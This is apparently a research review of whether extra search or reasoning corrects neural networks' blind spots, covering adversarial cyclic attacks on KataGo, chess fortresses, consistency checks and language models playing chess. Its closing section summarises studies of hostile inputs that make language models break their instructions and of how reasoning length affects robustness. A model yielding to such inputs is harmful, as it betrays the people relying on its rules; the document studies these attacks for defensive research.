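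Tseng and colleagues also built a ring on an 11×11 board in a position that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, this fell to 1.7 per cent. With 2,048 visits, the transformer correctly favoured Black even with the ring intact, giving White a 6.5 per cent chance.

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the same way. It became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so transformers may be slightly more robust. Both networks became more vulnerable as they grew stronger. They also cite concurrent work on a hybrid of the two designs, which handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

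Convolutions therefore can't be a necessary cause, which weakens the broad claim, in which Wu had 70 per cent confidence. Double counting is still a possible cause, since a transformer could also learn to add up local totals without checking for repeats. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem, although the fine-tuned adversary also beat their transformer on 13×13 boards, where information has a shorter distance to travel.

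The researchers consider self-play the likely remaining cause. A program that plays only itself meets only opponents with its own blind spots, so neither side learns to surround a ring or to rescue one. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a program with another method. Self-play also causes the shortage of rings in the data, so a test would have to vary the opponents and the number of rings separately.

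### How much extra search helps

In percentage points, defended networks benefit more from extra visits than the undefended KataGo does. The last column of the table converts each change to Elo, calculated here from the win rates.

| Network | Attack | Adversary's win rate with less search | Adversary's win rate with more search | Network's gain per doubling of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | 40 Elo |
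| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 55 Elo |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned again | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 Elo |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 35 Elo |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 Elo |
| After nine rounds | Many capturable stones | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 270 Elo |
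| After nine rounds | Passes at the start | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 305 Elo |

Each doubling of visits lowered the original adversary's win rate by about 2 percentage points and the other adversaries' win rates by 4 to 29. But win rates change slowly near 100 per cent, so this comparison understates how much search helped the undefended network. Against the adversaries that still won at high visits, the defended networks gained 30 to 70 Elo points per doubling, compared with 40 for the undefended network. They clearly gained more only against the two adversaries that performed poorly against search.

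In an appendix, Tseng and colleagues define inference-compute robustness as the rate at which a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program uses more computation per move. For a set of adversaries, they take the slowest rate, so a program scores low if extra computation helps it little against even one of them.

As a benchmark, each program also played a copy of itself that stayed at a fixed number of visits while its own visits increased. If search corrected a program's blind spots as well as it improves its ordinary play, the program would gain on the adversary as fast as on the copy. None of the defended networks did so against the strongest adversaries, though they came reasonably close against the gift attack and the adversary that leaves its stones open to capture. In ordinary play, KataGo's original network gained roughly 150 Elo points per doubling of visits, at least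 twice as much as any network in the table gained against an adversary that still won at high visits.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits could also come from the adversaries' training. The two that failed there had trained against opponents using at most 512 visits, but so had the ninth adversary, which still won 42 per cent of its games at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the starting point matters, because most of the adversaries that coped with long searches began from versions that could already beat a searching opponent. The original adversary's success against search also came late and abruptly, so an adversary that has stopped improving is weak evidence that a network is safe.

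### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that same month, but the researchers did not test them because their modified version of KataGo could not run them. Their results therefore do not show whether a cyclic attack can still beat KataGo's current networks, more than two years later.

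The record up to 2024 suggests that a freshly trained adversary would probably find a winning attack on KataGo. KataGo's developers had by then retrained it against two generations of the attack, and an adversary trained with about 9 per cent as much compute still won most of its games at 65,536 visits. However, KataGo learned to resist the second generation faster than the first. Wang and colleagues also found that each percentage point of win rate took more computation against a retrained network than against the original, and thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make the computation needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive. To test this on a current network, researchers would have to train a new adversary against it, because its results against old adversaries are little evidence of how it would handle new attacks.

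## Fortresses and constructed puzzles in chess

Chess programs misjudge some positions even when no opponent has trained to exploit their weaknesses. The clearest examples are fortresses, where one side has much less material but the other side cannot break through, so the game is a draw. A program that treats the extra material as an advantage may rate the position as winning until the game ends.

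The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose proposed a famous example. White is to move and has only a king and four pawns against a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. By the usual values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen), Black leads 33 to 4. But Black's king, queen and rooks are packed in among their own pawns at the left edge of the board, and none of them has a legal move. White's pawn on c6 guards b7, the only square the king could escape to.

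That leaves Black's three bishops, which all travel on dark squares. White's pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can't capture them, and they can't attack White's king as long as it stays on light squares. Four of White's seven legal moves keep it there, and they draw. The other three lose because they let Black's pieces out. One pushes the pawn on c6, and the other two capture a rook. A program that counts material will tend to choose one of the captures.

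### Why deeper search does not expose a fortress

If White plays correctly in the Penrose position, search never reaches a capture or checkmate that would contradict an evaluation in Black's favour. Every line leads to another position with the same locked pawns and extra material, so an evaluation that overrates Black in the first position will probably overrate Black in the others.

The fifty-move rule eventually settles the matter. It makes the game a draw once both players have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is 100 plies away when the count starts from zero. White has about four safe moves each turn and Black about 19, so the number of different lines of that length is roughly

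(4 × 19)^50 ≈ 10^94.

Black can avoid an earlier draw by repetition, and a search that scores Black as winning will assume that it does.

A program could settle the position much more easily by listing every arrangement of the pieces in the blockade and confirming that Black never gets out. The bishops have at most 26 dark squares between them, which allows 2,600 placements, and White's king has at most 25 light squares, so there are no more than 65,000 arrangements. A tree search instead works through sequences of moves, most of which pass through the same few arrangements in a different order.

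Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tried variants of the position on a web version of Stockfish running below full strength. It recognized the draw when Black had one bishop but not two. They suggest that engines misjudge the position once the extra material passes some threshold. The number of possible arrangements may matter more, since there are at most 650 with one bishop and 8,125 with two, and Stockfish stores positions it has already searched. Stockfish also recognized the draw with one bishop and three extra pawns, a combination worth about as much as two bishops, but not with a fourth extra pawn, so neither explanation is certain.

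The usual warning sign of a fortress is an advantage that stays about the same. In a position that is really winning, a deeper search tends to find a way to win more material or promote a pawn, and the evaluation rises. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Stockfish evaluated its position as seven pawns ahead after searching 11 billion positions. For over 100 moves after that, its evaluation stayed above three pawns, which normally means a better than 99 per cent chance of winning, but the game was a draw.

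An evaluation can also stay flat because the win is too many moves away for the search to reach. In a study Troitsky composed in 1916, White has five dark-squared bishops and can force checkmate only through a long manoeuvre. According to Zahavy and colleagues, engines miss it.

A program that misjudges a fortress can lose points when it still has a choice about entering one. In a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai, Black was losing and offered his queen. White took it, which allowed Black to lock the position so that White's extra queen could not break through. White could have won by declining the queen and fighting for Black's pawn on a5. Zahavy and colleagues report that many engines also take the queen. Searching further helps little if the engine scores the locked positions as winning.

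### AlphaZero on fortresses and other puzzles

Zahavy and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested AlphaZero on five sets of puzzles. One of these, the Penrose set, has 53 positions, including two by Penrose, many variants of them, and other fortresses and blocked positions. A few of the variants are wins or losses. The program only has to evaluate each position, with a loss scored as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1. It succeeds if its estimate after search is within 0.25 of the true result. A program could therefore fail on a position and still play it correctly.

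In the other four sets, the program has to find moves. The Challenge set consists of 15 puzzles that trick modern engines, many of which require a sacrifice to build a fortress. Hard Talkchess has 200 positions that computer-chess enthusiasts collected over the years. The remaining two sets are 560 difficult Lichess puzzles and STS, a test of strategic understanding with 1,088 positions.

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero, 1 million visits | AlphaZero, 100 million visits | Stockfish 15, 2 minutes | Stockfish 15, 20 minutes |
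|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | 40.9% | 45.3% | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Challenge | 28.9% | 30.0% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Hard Talkchess | 32.4% | 66.0% | 79.6% | 87.6% |
| Lichess | 85.5% | 93.7% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| STS | 96.0% | 97.0% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

With a hundred times as many visits, AlphaZero solved twice as many of the Hard Talkchess puzzles but only about two more positions in the Penrose set. This is good evidence that search does little to improve AlphaZero's evaluation of fortresses. Stockfish gained more in the Penrose set when it searched ten times as long, but it still misjudged over 40 per cent of the positions. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses, scored 54.5 per cent in two minutes, almost as much as Stockfish 15 scored in 20 minutes. Many of the 53 positions repeat the same blockade with a few pieces added or removed, so the set is less varied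 than its size might suggest.

To find out why AlphaZero failed, Zahavy and colleagues used a weaker version that needed less compute and solved only 3.6 per cent of the Penrose set at a million visits. In Penrose's original position, its value network scored White's moves as winning, while its search scored them as losing. They then trained another copy that started half its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without showing it any solutions. This copy solved 96.2 per cent of the Penrose set, and its value network evaluated the original position as a draw without search. The solve rate on the Challenge set rose from 11.8 to 76.5 per cent.

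The errors on the Penrose set therefore come mainly from the network, which lacked training data for such positions. The same kind of network can represent these fortresses, and when it does, the same search evaluates them correctly.

The network still generalized fairly narrowly. When Zahavy and colleagues trained AlphaZero on 36 randomly chosen positions from the Penrose set, it solved 15 of the other 17, which included variants of positions it had trained on. When they held out Penrose's original position and all its variants, it solved only 2 of 17. Similarly, after retraining on cyclic positions, KataGo learned to handle the kinds of ring it had trained on but still lost to new ones.

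The last failures in the Penrose set disappeared when some training games began with the fifty-move count already partly used up. At a count of 80 plies, for example, the draw is only 20 plies away, so self-play reaches the true result much sooner. The network can then learn the nearly finished positions first and work backwards to earlier ones.

### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether several players with different styles could solve more puzzles than one. Their program, AZ_db, has a single network with an extra input that says which of ten players it should be. Player 0 trains only to win. The others also receive a bonus based on how often each piece stands on each square in their games. If d is the distance between a player's averages and those of its most similar teammate, and ℓ is the distance the designers want, the bonus is multiplied by

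1 − (d/ℓ)³.

Players that are too similar therefore earn more by moving apart, and players that are already too different earn more by becoming alike.

Each player searches a puzzle separately, and a rule based on their value estimates picks one answer. With 100 million visits per player, the team solved 77.6 per cent of Hard Talkchess, compared with 66.0 for ordinary AlphaZero. At least one player had the answer in 84.2 per cent of the puzzles, but the rule didn't always pick that player. Some of the gain comes from the team using ten searches per puzzle to AlphaZero's one. However, in a separate test on the Lichess puzzles, different players together solved more than the best player did by repeating its search the same number of times.

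On the Penrose set, the team scored 49.7 per cent and AlphaZero scored 45.3. Player 0 alone scored 50.3, so choosing among the players added nothing. Sharing a network with varied teammates may have helped player 0, since the team's games cover more kinds of position. Some players solved Penrose's own two positions, but the overall gain on fortresses was only two or three positions out of 53.

In games against AlphaZero at 400 visits per move, player 0 was about 30 Elo points stronger. Choosing the best player for each opening, based on earlier games from that opening, raised the lead to 50.

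### Sacrifices that selective search neglects

Some puzzles require a program to find an unlikely move as well as judge the position it leads to. In 2021, the chess grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several Leela networks on fortresses that he had altered by adding or removing pieces. According to Zahavy and colleagues' summary of his results, even the best network failed some of them after a million visits. In many cases, Leela missed the right move because its search had hardly explored that move. In others, it found the move but misjudged the position. Leela did better when it explored more widely, or when Steingrimsson considered several of its top moves and guided it through the stages of a position.

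More exploration makes search less selective, but it cannot correct a value network that misjudges the finished fortress. In puzzles where a player has to sacrifice a piece to build the fortress, the policy may give the sacrifice a low prior, and the value network may score the resulting position as lost. This may be why 100 times as much search hardly helped AlphaZero on the Challenge set.

In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) studied a puzzle in which the difficulty is finding the move. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970, and the English grandmaster James Plaskett made it famous by showing it to players at a 1987 tournament, where only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White is behind in material but can force checkmate in 15 moves. White starts with a knight check, gives up the knight two moves later, and eventually promotes pawns to pieces weaker than a queen.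 The original has a flaw that lets Black escape the mate, so Maharaj and colleagues also tested a corrected version with one knight on a different square.

In the original version of the puzzle, Stockfish 14 evaluated the position as nearly three pawns better for Black at a nominal depth of 30 plies, and the winning move was not among its top five. In the corrected version, it found the mate at depth 37, after searching about 1.9 billion positions in 24 minutes. Stockfish also searches selectively. It searches moves near the end of its list less deeply, and the sacrifice was probably one of them. These shortcuts matter less as the search gets deeper, so it eventually examined the right line.

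Leela had not found the mate after searching 60 million positions. Of these, 92.5 per cent followed a knight capture, to which its policy gave a prior probability of 15.8 per cent. The winning check had a prior of 7.4 per cent and received 7.4 per cent of the search. The paper lists a promotion to a rook as Leela's preferred move, which is hard to reconcile with these shares because Leela normally plays the move with the most visits. A prior of 7.4 per cent is high enough for the search to try the check early. The larger obstacle was that the line looks bad for White until the search has found the whole mate.

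Leela's full search stopped at 60 million positions without finding the mate. About 4.4 million of those positions followed the correct first move. When Maharaj and colleagues played that move for it, Leela found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions. If the move's share of the full search had stayed the same, Leela would have found the mate after about 74 million positions in total, so it was probably closer to succeeding than the failed search makes it appear.

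Leela was still much less efficient. On tournament hardware, Stockfish searches about 1,084 positions in the time Leela searches one. By that measure, Maharaj and colleagues gave Leela 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish used. After the first move, Leela needed only 5.5 million positions, compared with Stockfish's 500 million. They count this as a strength, but by the same measure Leela's search used about 12 times as much computing power. These results come from one puzzle and 2021 versions of both programs, so they are weak evidence of how often either program misses such moves.

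### Evaluations that contradict each other

Researchers can find errors without knowing the right answer by checking whether a program's evaluations agree with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compared Leela's evaluations of pairs of positions that must have the same value under perfect play. If the two evaluations differ widely, at least one must be wrong.

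One check rotates or reflects a board without pawns or castling, which gives an equivalent position because the other pieces move the same way in every direction. Another swaps the two players' positions. The remaining two compare the evaluation before and after a move, one using the only legal move and the other using the move Leela recommends. Leela searched with 400 visits, and its evaluations run from −1 to +1.

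| Check | Positions tested | Difference above 0.25 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players swapped | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move that allowed checkmate. After the move, its estimate fell to zero.

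The failure rate was highest for the rotated boards, which Fluri and colleagues generated at random and which are probably the least familiar. The errors presumably start in the network, which has to learn much the same pattern separately for different parts of the board. Leela's networks receive the board from the perspective of the player to move, so swapping the players barely changes the input. This makes the near-perfect result for swapped players less impressive.

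Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The decline was close to a power law. If that trend continued, removing 99 per cent of the failures would take between 160 and 6,000 times as much search. When Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to look for bad cases at 1,600 visits, it found differences above 0.75 about nine times as often as random sampling did. Stockfish also failed every type of check, both with its neural network and with its older handcrafted formula, so such errors are not limited to AlphaZero-style programs.

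A program can pass these consistency checks and still misjudge a fortress. If it scores every position in the blockade as equally winning, its evaluation doesn't change after the recommended move, so the check detects no error. Such checks can detect only errors that vary between related positions.

### Transformers and current engines

Monroe and Chalmers claim that their transformer networks recognize fortresses that top conventional engines struggle with. Their main evidence is a drawn game in which Stockfish evaluated its position as winning for over 100 moves. Leela, using one of their networks, had been losing but built a fortress. They later ran a larger network, CF-240M, without search on a position from the game. The network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 per cent and estimated the chance of a draw at 76 per cent, with a 22 per cent chance of losing.

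Monroe and Chalmers give a second example, in which Leela trapped a Stockfish rook behind a pawn and won. CF-240M gave the trapping move a probability of 37 per cent, the highest of any move. When they removed a White pawn that the trap depended on, the probability fell to 5 per cent. The network's estimate of Black's winning chances also fell, even though Black was now a pawn better off. This suggests that the network was responding to the trapped rook as well as to material.

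These examples show that a network can judge a locked position better in one pass than Stockfish does after searching billions of positions. They don't show how reliably it does so, because Monroe and Chalmers chose them from games that their own networks had drawn or won. A fortress from a real game is also more likely to resemble the network's training positions than Penrose's position with three dark-squared bishops is.

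Both programs have become much stronger since these tests. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer transformer design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela, which has since beaten Stockfish in major computer tournaments. *PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,692, compared with 2,747 for the original Stockfish. Some of this progress has probably carried over to fortresses, since Stockfish 15 solved 56.6 per cent of the Penrose set in 20 minutes, while Stockfish 8 solved only 32.2 per cent.

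A high rating is weak evidence that a program can handle any particular fortress. Stockfish 15 solved nearly all the Lichess and STS puzzles but failed over 40 per cent of the Penrose set. No comparable results seem to have appeared for Stockfish 18 or Leela's 2026 networks. A new test would need different fortresses, because the Penrose set has been public since 2023 and a network can learn its blockades by playing games that start from them.

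## Whether a language model's written reasoning works like search

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one pass through the network, just as a policy network needs one pass to return a move. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and developers can let them write more or fewer steps, much as they can give a Go program more or fewer visits. An answer written without these steps seems to correspond to the policy, and the steps seem to correspond to the search.

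A language model's written reasoning is like search in that it uses extra computation on a particular problem once the problem is known. But Monte Carlo tree search gets much of its reliability from parts that written reasoning doesn't have.

### What replaces the parts of MCTS

MCTS applies the exact rules of the game, takes its evaluations from a value network and uses stored visit counts to return to neglected moves. In ordinary written reasoning, a single network proposes a move, describes the resulting position and judges it, while reading what it has already written. If it describes the position incorrectly, the rest of that line analyses the wrong position. The text is its only record of the alternatives, and no formula makes it return to a move it has dropped. Unlike a table of visit counts, however, text can state a general reason. In the Penrose position, one correct sentence about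 the locked pawns would settle what MCTS can miss even in a very long search. The model still has to produce that sentence and distinguish it from plausible wrong ones.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tested designs between these two extremes. Their model, MAV, has 2.7 billion parameters and uses the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but they trained it only on text records of chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. MAV can list the legal moves in a position with an estimated chance of winning for each, and it can write out the position that results from a given move.

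Schultz and colleagues use the term "external search" for a setup in which an ordinary program runs MCTS and keeps the tree and the visit counts. MAV supplies the next positions, the legal moves, the results of finished games, the priors and the values, although in Hex a conventional game program still applied the rules. The table gives Elo ratings on a separate scale for each game, where a basic MCTS player without a network is rated 0.

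| MAV's visits per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,367 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 500 | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 1,602 | – | – |

With 2,000 visits, search added 340 points in chess and 324 in Chess960. On a scale tied to published Stockfish ratings, the chess rating rose from 2,923 to 3,209, but these searches averaged about 12 minutes each, and the published ratings are for fast games. The gains in Connect Four and Hex are slightly overstated because the version without search scored moves with a cruder method, which lowered MAV's chess rating by 50 points.

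Search helped MAV less than it helped AlphaZero and Leela, which each gained more than 500 points from 400 visits in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. The rating scales differ, and MAV already scores every legal move without search, so search has less to add. MAV's priors also limit the search. They are based on its value estimates and give 95 per cent of the probability to the five highest-rated moves, then split the other 5 per cent equally among all legal moves. With 30 legal moves, a move outside the top five has a prior of about 0.0017. If the exploration constant c is 1.5 and the move's estimated value is 0.3 below the favourite's, the search first tries it after about 14,000 visits, seven times the largest search in the table.

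MAV learned to apply the rules reliably. On randomly generated chess boards unlike any in normal play, its preferred move was legal 99.6 per cent of the time, and it wrote the next position correctly just as often. If errors are independent, it would follow a line of 20 moves correctly about 92 per cent of the time. The search discards output it can't read, but it can't detect a wrong position written in the right format. Schultz and colleagues don't report how good MAV's moves were on the random boards. In Chess960, search improved MAV's play about as much as in ordinary chess, but MAV had trained on Chess960, so this doesn't test it on an unfamiliar game. The network built by Ruoss and colleagues, which had trained on ordinary chess, matched MAV in that game and was 70 points behind it in Chess960.

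In internal search, the language model also keeps track of the search tree. Schultz and colleagues trained MAV further on search trees written out as text, up to three moves deep and five wide, with Stockfish's values for the positions. MAV then wrote out a whole tree and chose a move in a single response. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 positions, and playing strength rose with the size of the tree, up to two moves deep and four wide. In one example, MAV initially ranked a move to d6 highest, but after searching one move further along its top three lines, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

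Written reasoning can therefore work as search, at least for small trees. But this model learned a fixed procedure from examples that included an engine's evaluations. An ordinary reasoning model has no set tree to fill in, and in most subjects no program like Stockfish exists to label its training examples.

### Chess scores without written reasoning

A correct answer after several lines of reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning produced it. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a language model with 25 million parameters, only on chess positions and their best moves. KinGPT writes the move without any reasoning. On 300 puzzles with a forced mate in one, two or three moves, it found the right move in 84.6 per cent of positions. ChessGPT, a model with 3 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on chess games and websites, found it in 27.9 per cent.

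KinGPT also did better than C1-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that reasons in words before it answers. Across 20 types of puzzle, KinGPT chose the right first move in 70.3 per cent of cases and C1-4B in 53.6 per cent, though they were tested on different samples of puzzles. C1-4B used 178 tokens per answer on average, and KinGPT used 10.

Tang concludes that pattern matching explains most of the high scores of chess-trained language models. The results show that a model can solve these puzzles without written reasoning. They don't show that C1-4B's reasoning was useless, since Tang didn't test it with the reasoning removed, or that KinGPT only matches patterns, since a network can look a few moves ahead internally, as Leela's does. Another version of KinGPT, trained only on positions from Stockfish's games, found the right move in 2.2 per cent of positions. Tang attributes this to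 the kind of position in its training data, but this version also trained on about 245 times fewer positions.

Tang then gave ordinary language models some of the parts they lack, using a checking program that rejected illegal moves, listed the legal ones, and used Stockfish to reject legal moves that didn't bring mate closer. The model had up to ten tries. RedPajama, a general model with 3 billion parameters, produced a correct move in 21.2 per cent of positions, up from 1.2 per cent, and a legal move in 95.3 per cent, up from 19.3 per cent. With ten tries but no feedback, it produced a correct move in only 2.0 per cent of positions and a legal move in 50.8 per cent.

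The feedback clearly helped RedPajama follow the rules, but it may not have helped it choose among legal moves. The two positions Tang prints have 50 and 33 legal moves, so ten different legal moves picked at random would include the best one 20 per cent of the time in the first and 30 per cent in the second. That is as good as RedPajama's result. ChessGPT's score rose only to 33.8 per cent with the checker, but to 58.7 per cent with ten tries and no feedback.

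### Common, nearby and random positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested general-purpose models on three classes of 500 positions each: common, nearby and random. Each common position appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers made the nearby positions by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the start, and kept only those missing from the database. For the random positions, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board.

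The score for each move was how much it worsened Stockfish's evaluation, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum. The models, all since replaced by newer ones, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash from Google and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. Only GPT-5 played with two amounts of reasoning, and the table compares them.

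| Positions | Average loss, minimal reasoning | Average loss, moderate reasoning | Legal moves, minimal reasoning | Legal moves, moderate reasoning | Tokens per position, moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 56 | 9 | 97.0% | 100% | 3,426 |
| Nearby | 441 | 70 | 79.0% | 100% | 11,800 |
| Random | 838 | 287 | 35.0% | 87.6% | 16,953 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 largely failed in random positions, where even its legal moves were no better than random moves. The other companies' models had the same difficulty at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini's moves were illegal in 0.2 per cent of common positions and 51.6 per cent of random ones, and Claude's in 2.2 and 72.0 per cent. Claude's rate in random positions is partly due to a 1,024-token limit on its answers. In 40 per cent of those positions, it began to reason in text, against the instructions, and reached the limit.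 Without those answers, 54.3 per cent of its moves were illegal.

Moderate reasoning improved GPT-5's play in every class, but Pleiss and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. For their main analysis, they read the same answers in a different notation from the one used in the table, and found that moderate reasoning cut the average loss by 77 per cent in common positions, 85 per cent in nearby ones and 65 per cent in random ones. They calculate a gain per 1,000 tokens of 22.5 per cent in common positions but only 3.8 per cent in random ones.

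This measure makes a large gap almost inevitable. GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens in a random position, so even perfect play, which would cut the loss by 100 per cent, would count as a gain of only 5.9 per cent per 1,000 tokens. The measure also averages over the whole response, so it doesn't show what another 1,000 tokens would add. Measured in centipawns instead, GPT-5's gain per 1,000 tokens was about 33 in random positions and 13 in common ones, by the table's figures, but it had far more room to improve in the random ones.

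A better argument for their conclusion is that the relative gap widened with more reasoning. GPT-5's loss was about 16 times as high in random positions as in common ones with minimal reasoning, and 25 times as high with moderate reasoning. But some of this gap comes from the positions. Leela, searching for two seconds a move, lost between 3.9 and 53.7 centipawns depending on the class of position, a ratio of nearly 14. Random positions may be unfamiliar to Leela too, but they are also sharper, and a single mistake in them tends to lose more.

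Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. But the player to move is in check in 54 per cent of the random positions, compared with 0.4 per cent of the common ones, and a player in check must get out of it. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move in 21.9 per cent of the random positions where it was in check and in 0.9 per cent of the others, so nearly all its remaining illegal moves there came from failing to notice or answer a check. Leela made no illegal moves, but the program around its network allows only legal ones, so we can't infer anything about the network from this result.

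The researchers also report that progress on random positions is slowing. The loss fell by 9 per cent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by a further 6 per cent from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. More reasoning in GPT-5 reduced the loss by far more than either change of model. In this experiment, then, written reasoning did some of what decision-time search does. It improved play most, in absolute terms, where the direct answer was worst.

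### Rotated and mirrored boards

Before it can calculate, a language model has to read the board correctly from text. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) checked this by asking six models to evaluate pairs of equivalent positions, as Fluri and colleagues had done with Leela. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Turbo, all of which now have successors. Only Gemini reasoned before answering. Each test used 500 pairs, and two evaluations counted as consistent if they differed by no more than 300 centipawns, or three pawns.

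All six models failed when Hu and colleagues rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees. The share of consistent pairs ranged from 1.6 per cent for DeepSeek to 10.6 per cent for Grok. Mirroring the board from left to right caused fewer inconsistencies, with DeepSeek consistent in 76.0 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 73.2 per cent.

Many of the errors came from misreading the board. The models declined to evaluate rotated positions 1,367 times, and the same positions before rotation 355 times. They called the rotated position illegal in 1,324 of these refusals and gave extra kings as the reason in 818, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. The text format the models received normally starts with Black's pieces and ends with White's. Rotation reverses this order, while mirroring only reverses the squares within each row. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models rely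 on the usual order of the text instead of working out where the pieces stand.

These positions were odd even before rotation, which also made them difficult. Hu and colleagues had created them by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the rotated position had also lost the right to castle, so the two positions are only approximately equivalent. Each model evaluated each position only once, so some of the differences may be chance variation between answers.

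The test also doesn't show whether reasoning would fix the errors, because no model took it both with and without reasoning. Gemini used reasoning on another set of positions and still claimed a forced mate in 297 of its 437 numerical answers, although Stockfish had found no forced mates in those positions at a fairly shallow depth. A language model that misreads the board has much the same problem as MuZero when its learned model of the game is wrong, and looking further ahead doesn't correct it.

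### Reasoning time and hostile inputs

The nearest equivalent to the adversaries in Go is a person who writes an input to make a language model break its instructions. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that longer reasoning often protects against such inputs. They tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which newer models have since replaced. They varied both the attacker's effort and the model's reasoning time, and did not train the models on the attacks.

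On tasks with a clear rule, such as doing arithmetic while ignoring a marked passage of text, attacks generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. In some settings, a little reasoning at first made attacks more successful, much as attacks on KataGo worked slightly more often with five visits than with its policy alone. Results were mixed when the rule was vague, for instance about what counts as harmful advice. Attackers could then find requests that didn't clearly break the rule, and more reasoning didn't stop them. Zaremba and colleagues claim only that reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already knows to unfamiliar inputs, which is close to what decision-time search is supposed to do in unfamiliar positions.

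Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test with 12 open-source models, allowing them 100 to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. Their results agree with OpenAI's when only the final answer is judged. QwQ-32B ignored unrelated instructions in a document about 35 per cent of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75 per cent with the longest. Longer reasoning made little difference for harmful requests.

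The result reversed when Wu and colleagues also counted unwanted content in the reasoning itself. One model, R1-Qwen-14B, fell from about 90 per cent robustness with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20 per cent with 16,000. If every token has at least a probability p of being unwanted, the chance that at least one appears in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in 10,000, this is 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. The two results are compatible, because a model can write down a bad idea, reject it and still give a good answer. MCTS likewise tries many bad moves on its internal board without playing them. But a language model's bad steps can have effects before the final answer, because other people may be able to read the reasoning and some models use outside tools while they reason.

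*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that the benefit varies because extra reasoning adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. Models that are already robust should therefore gain the most. The paper reports support for this across several models and kinds of attack. For example, reasoning also helped less robust models when the attacks were weaker and changed the input less.

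This is close to the view that search repeats the network's mistakes, because it implies that extra computation helps most where the network is already roughly right. The evidence from games is less clear. Against the strongest Go adversaries, the retrained KataGo networks didn't consistently gain more from extra visits than the undefended network did. In the chess test of GPT-5, moderate reasoning cut the loss by the smallest percentage in random positions, which fits the hypothesis. But it cut the loss by the largest percentage in nearby positions, not in the common ones that GPT-5 had probably seen most often.

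## What board games can and cannot show about strategic deception by language models

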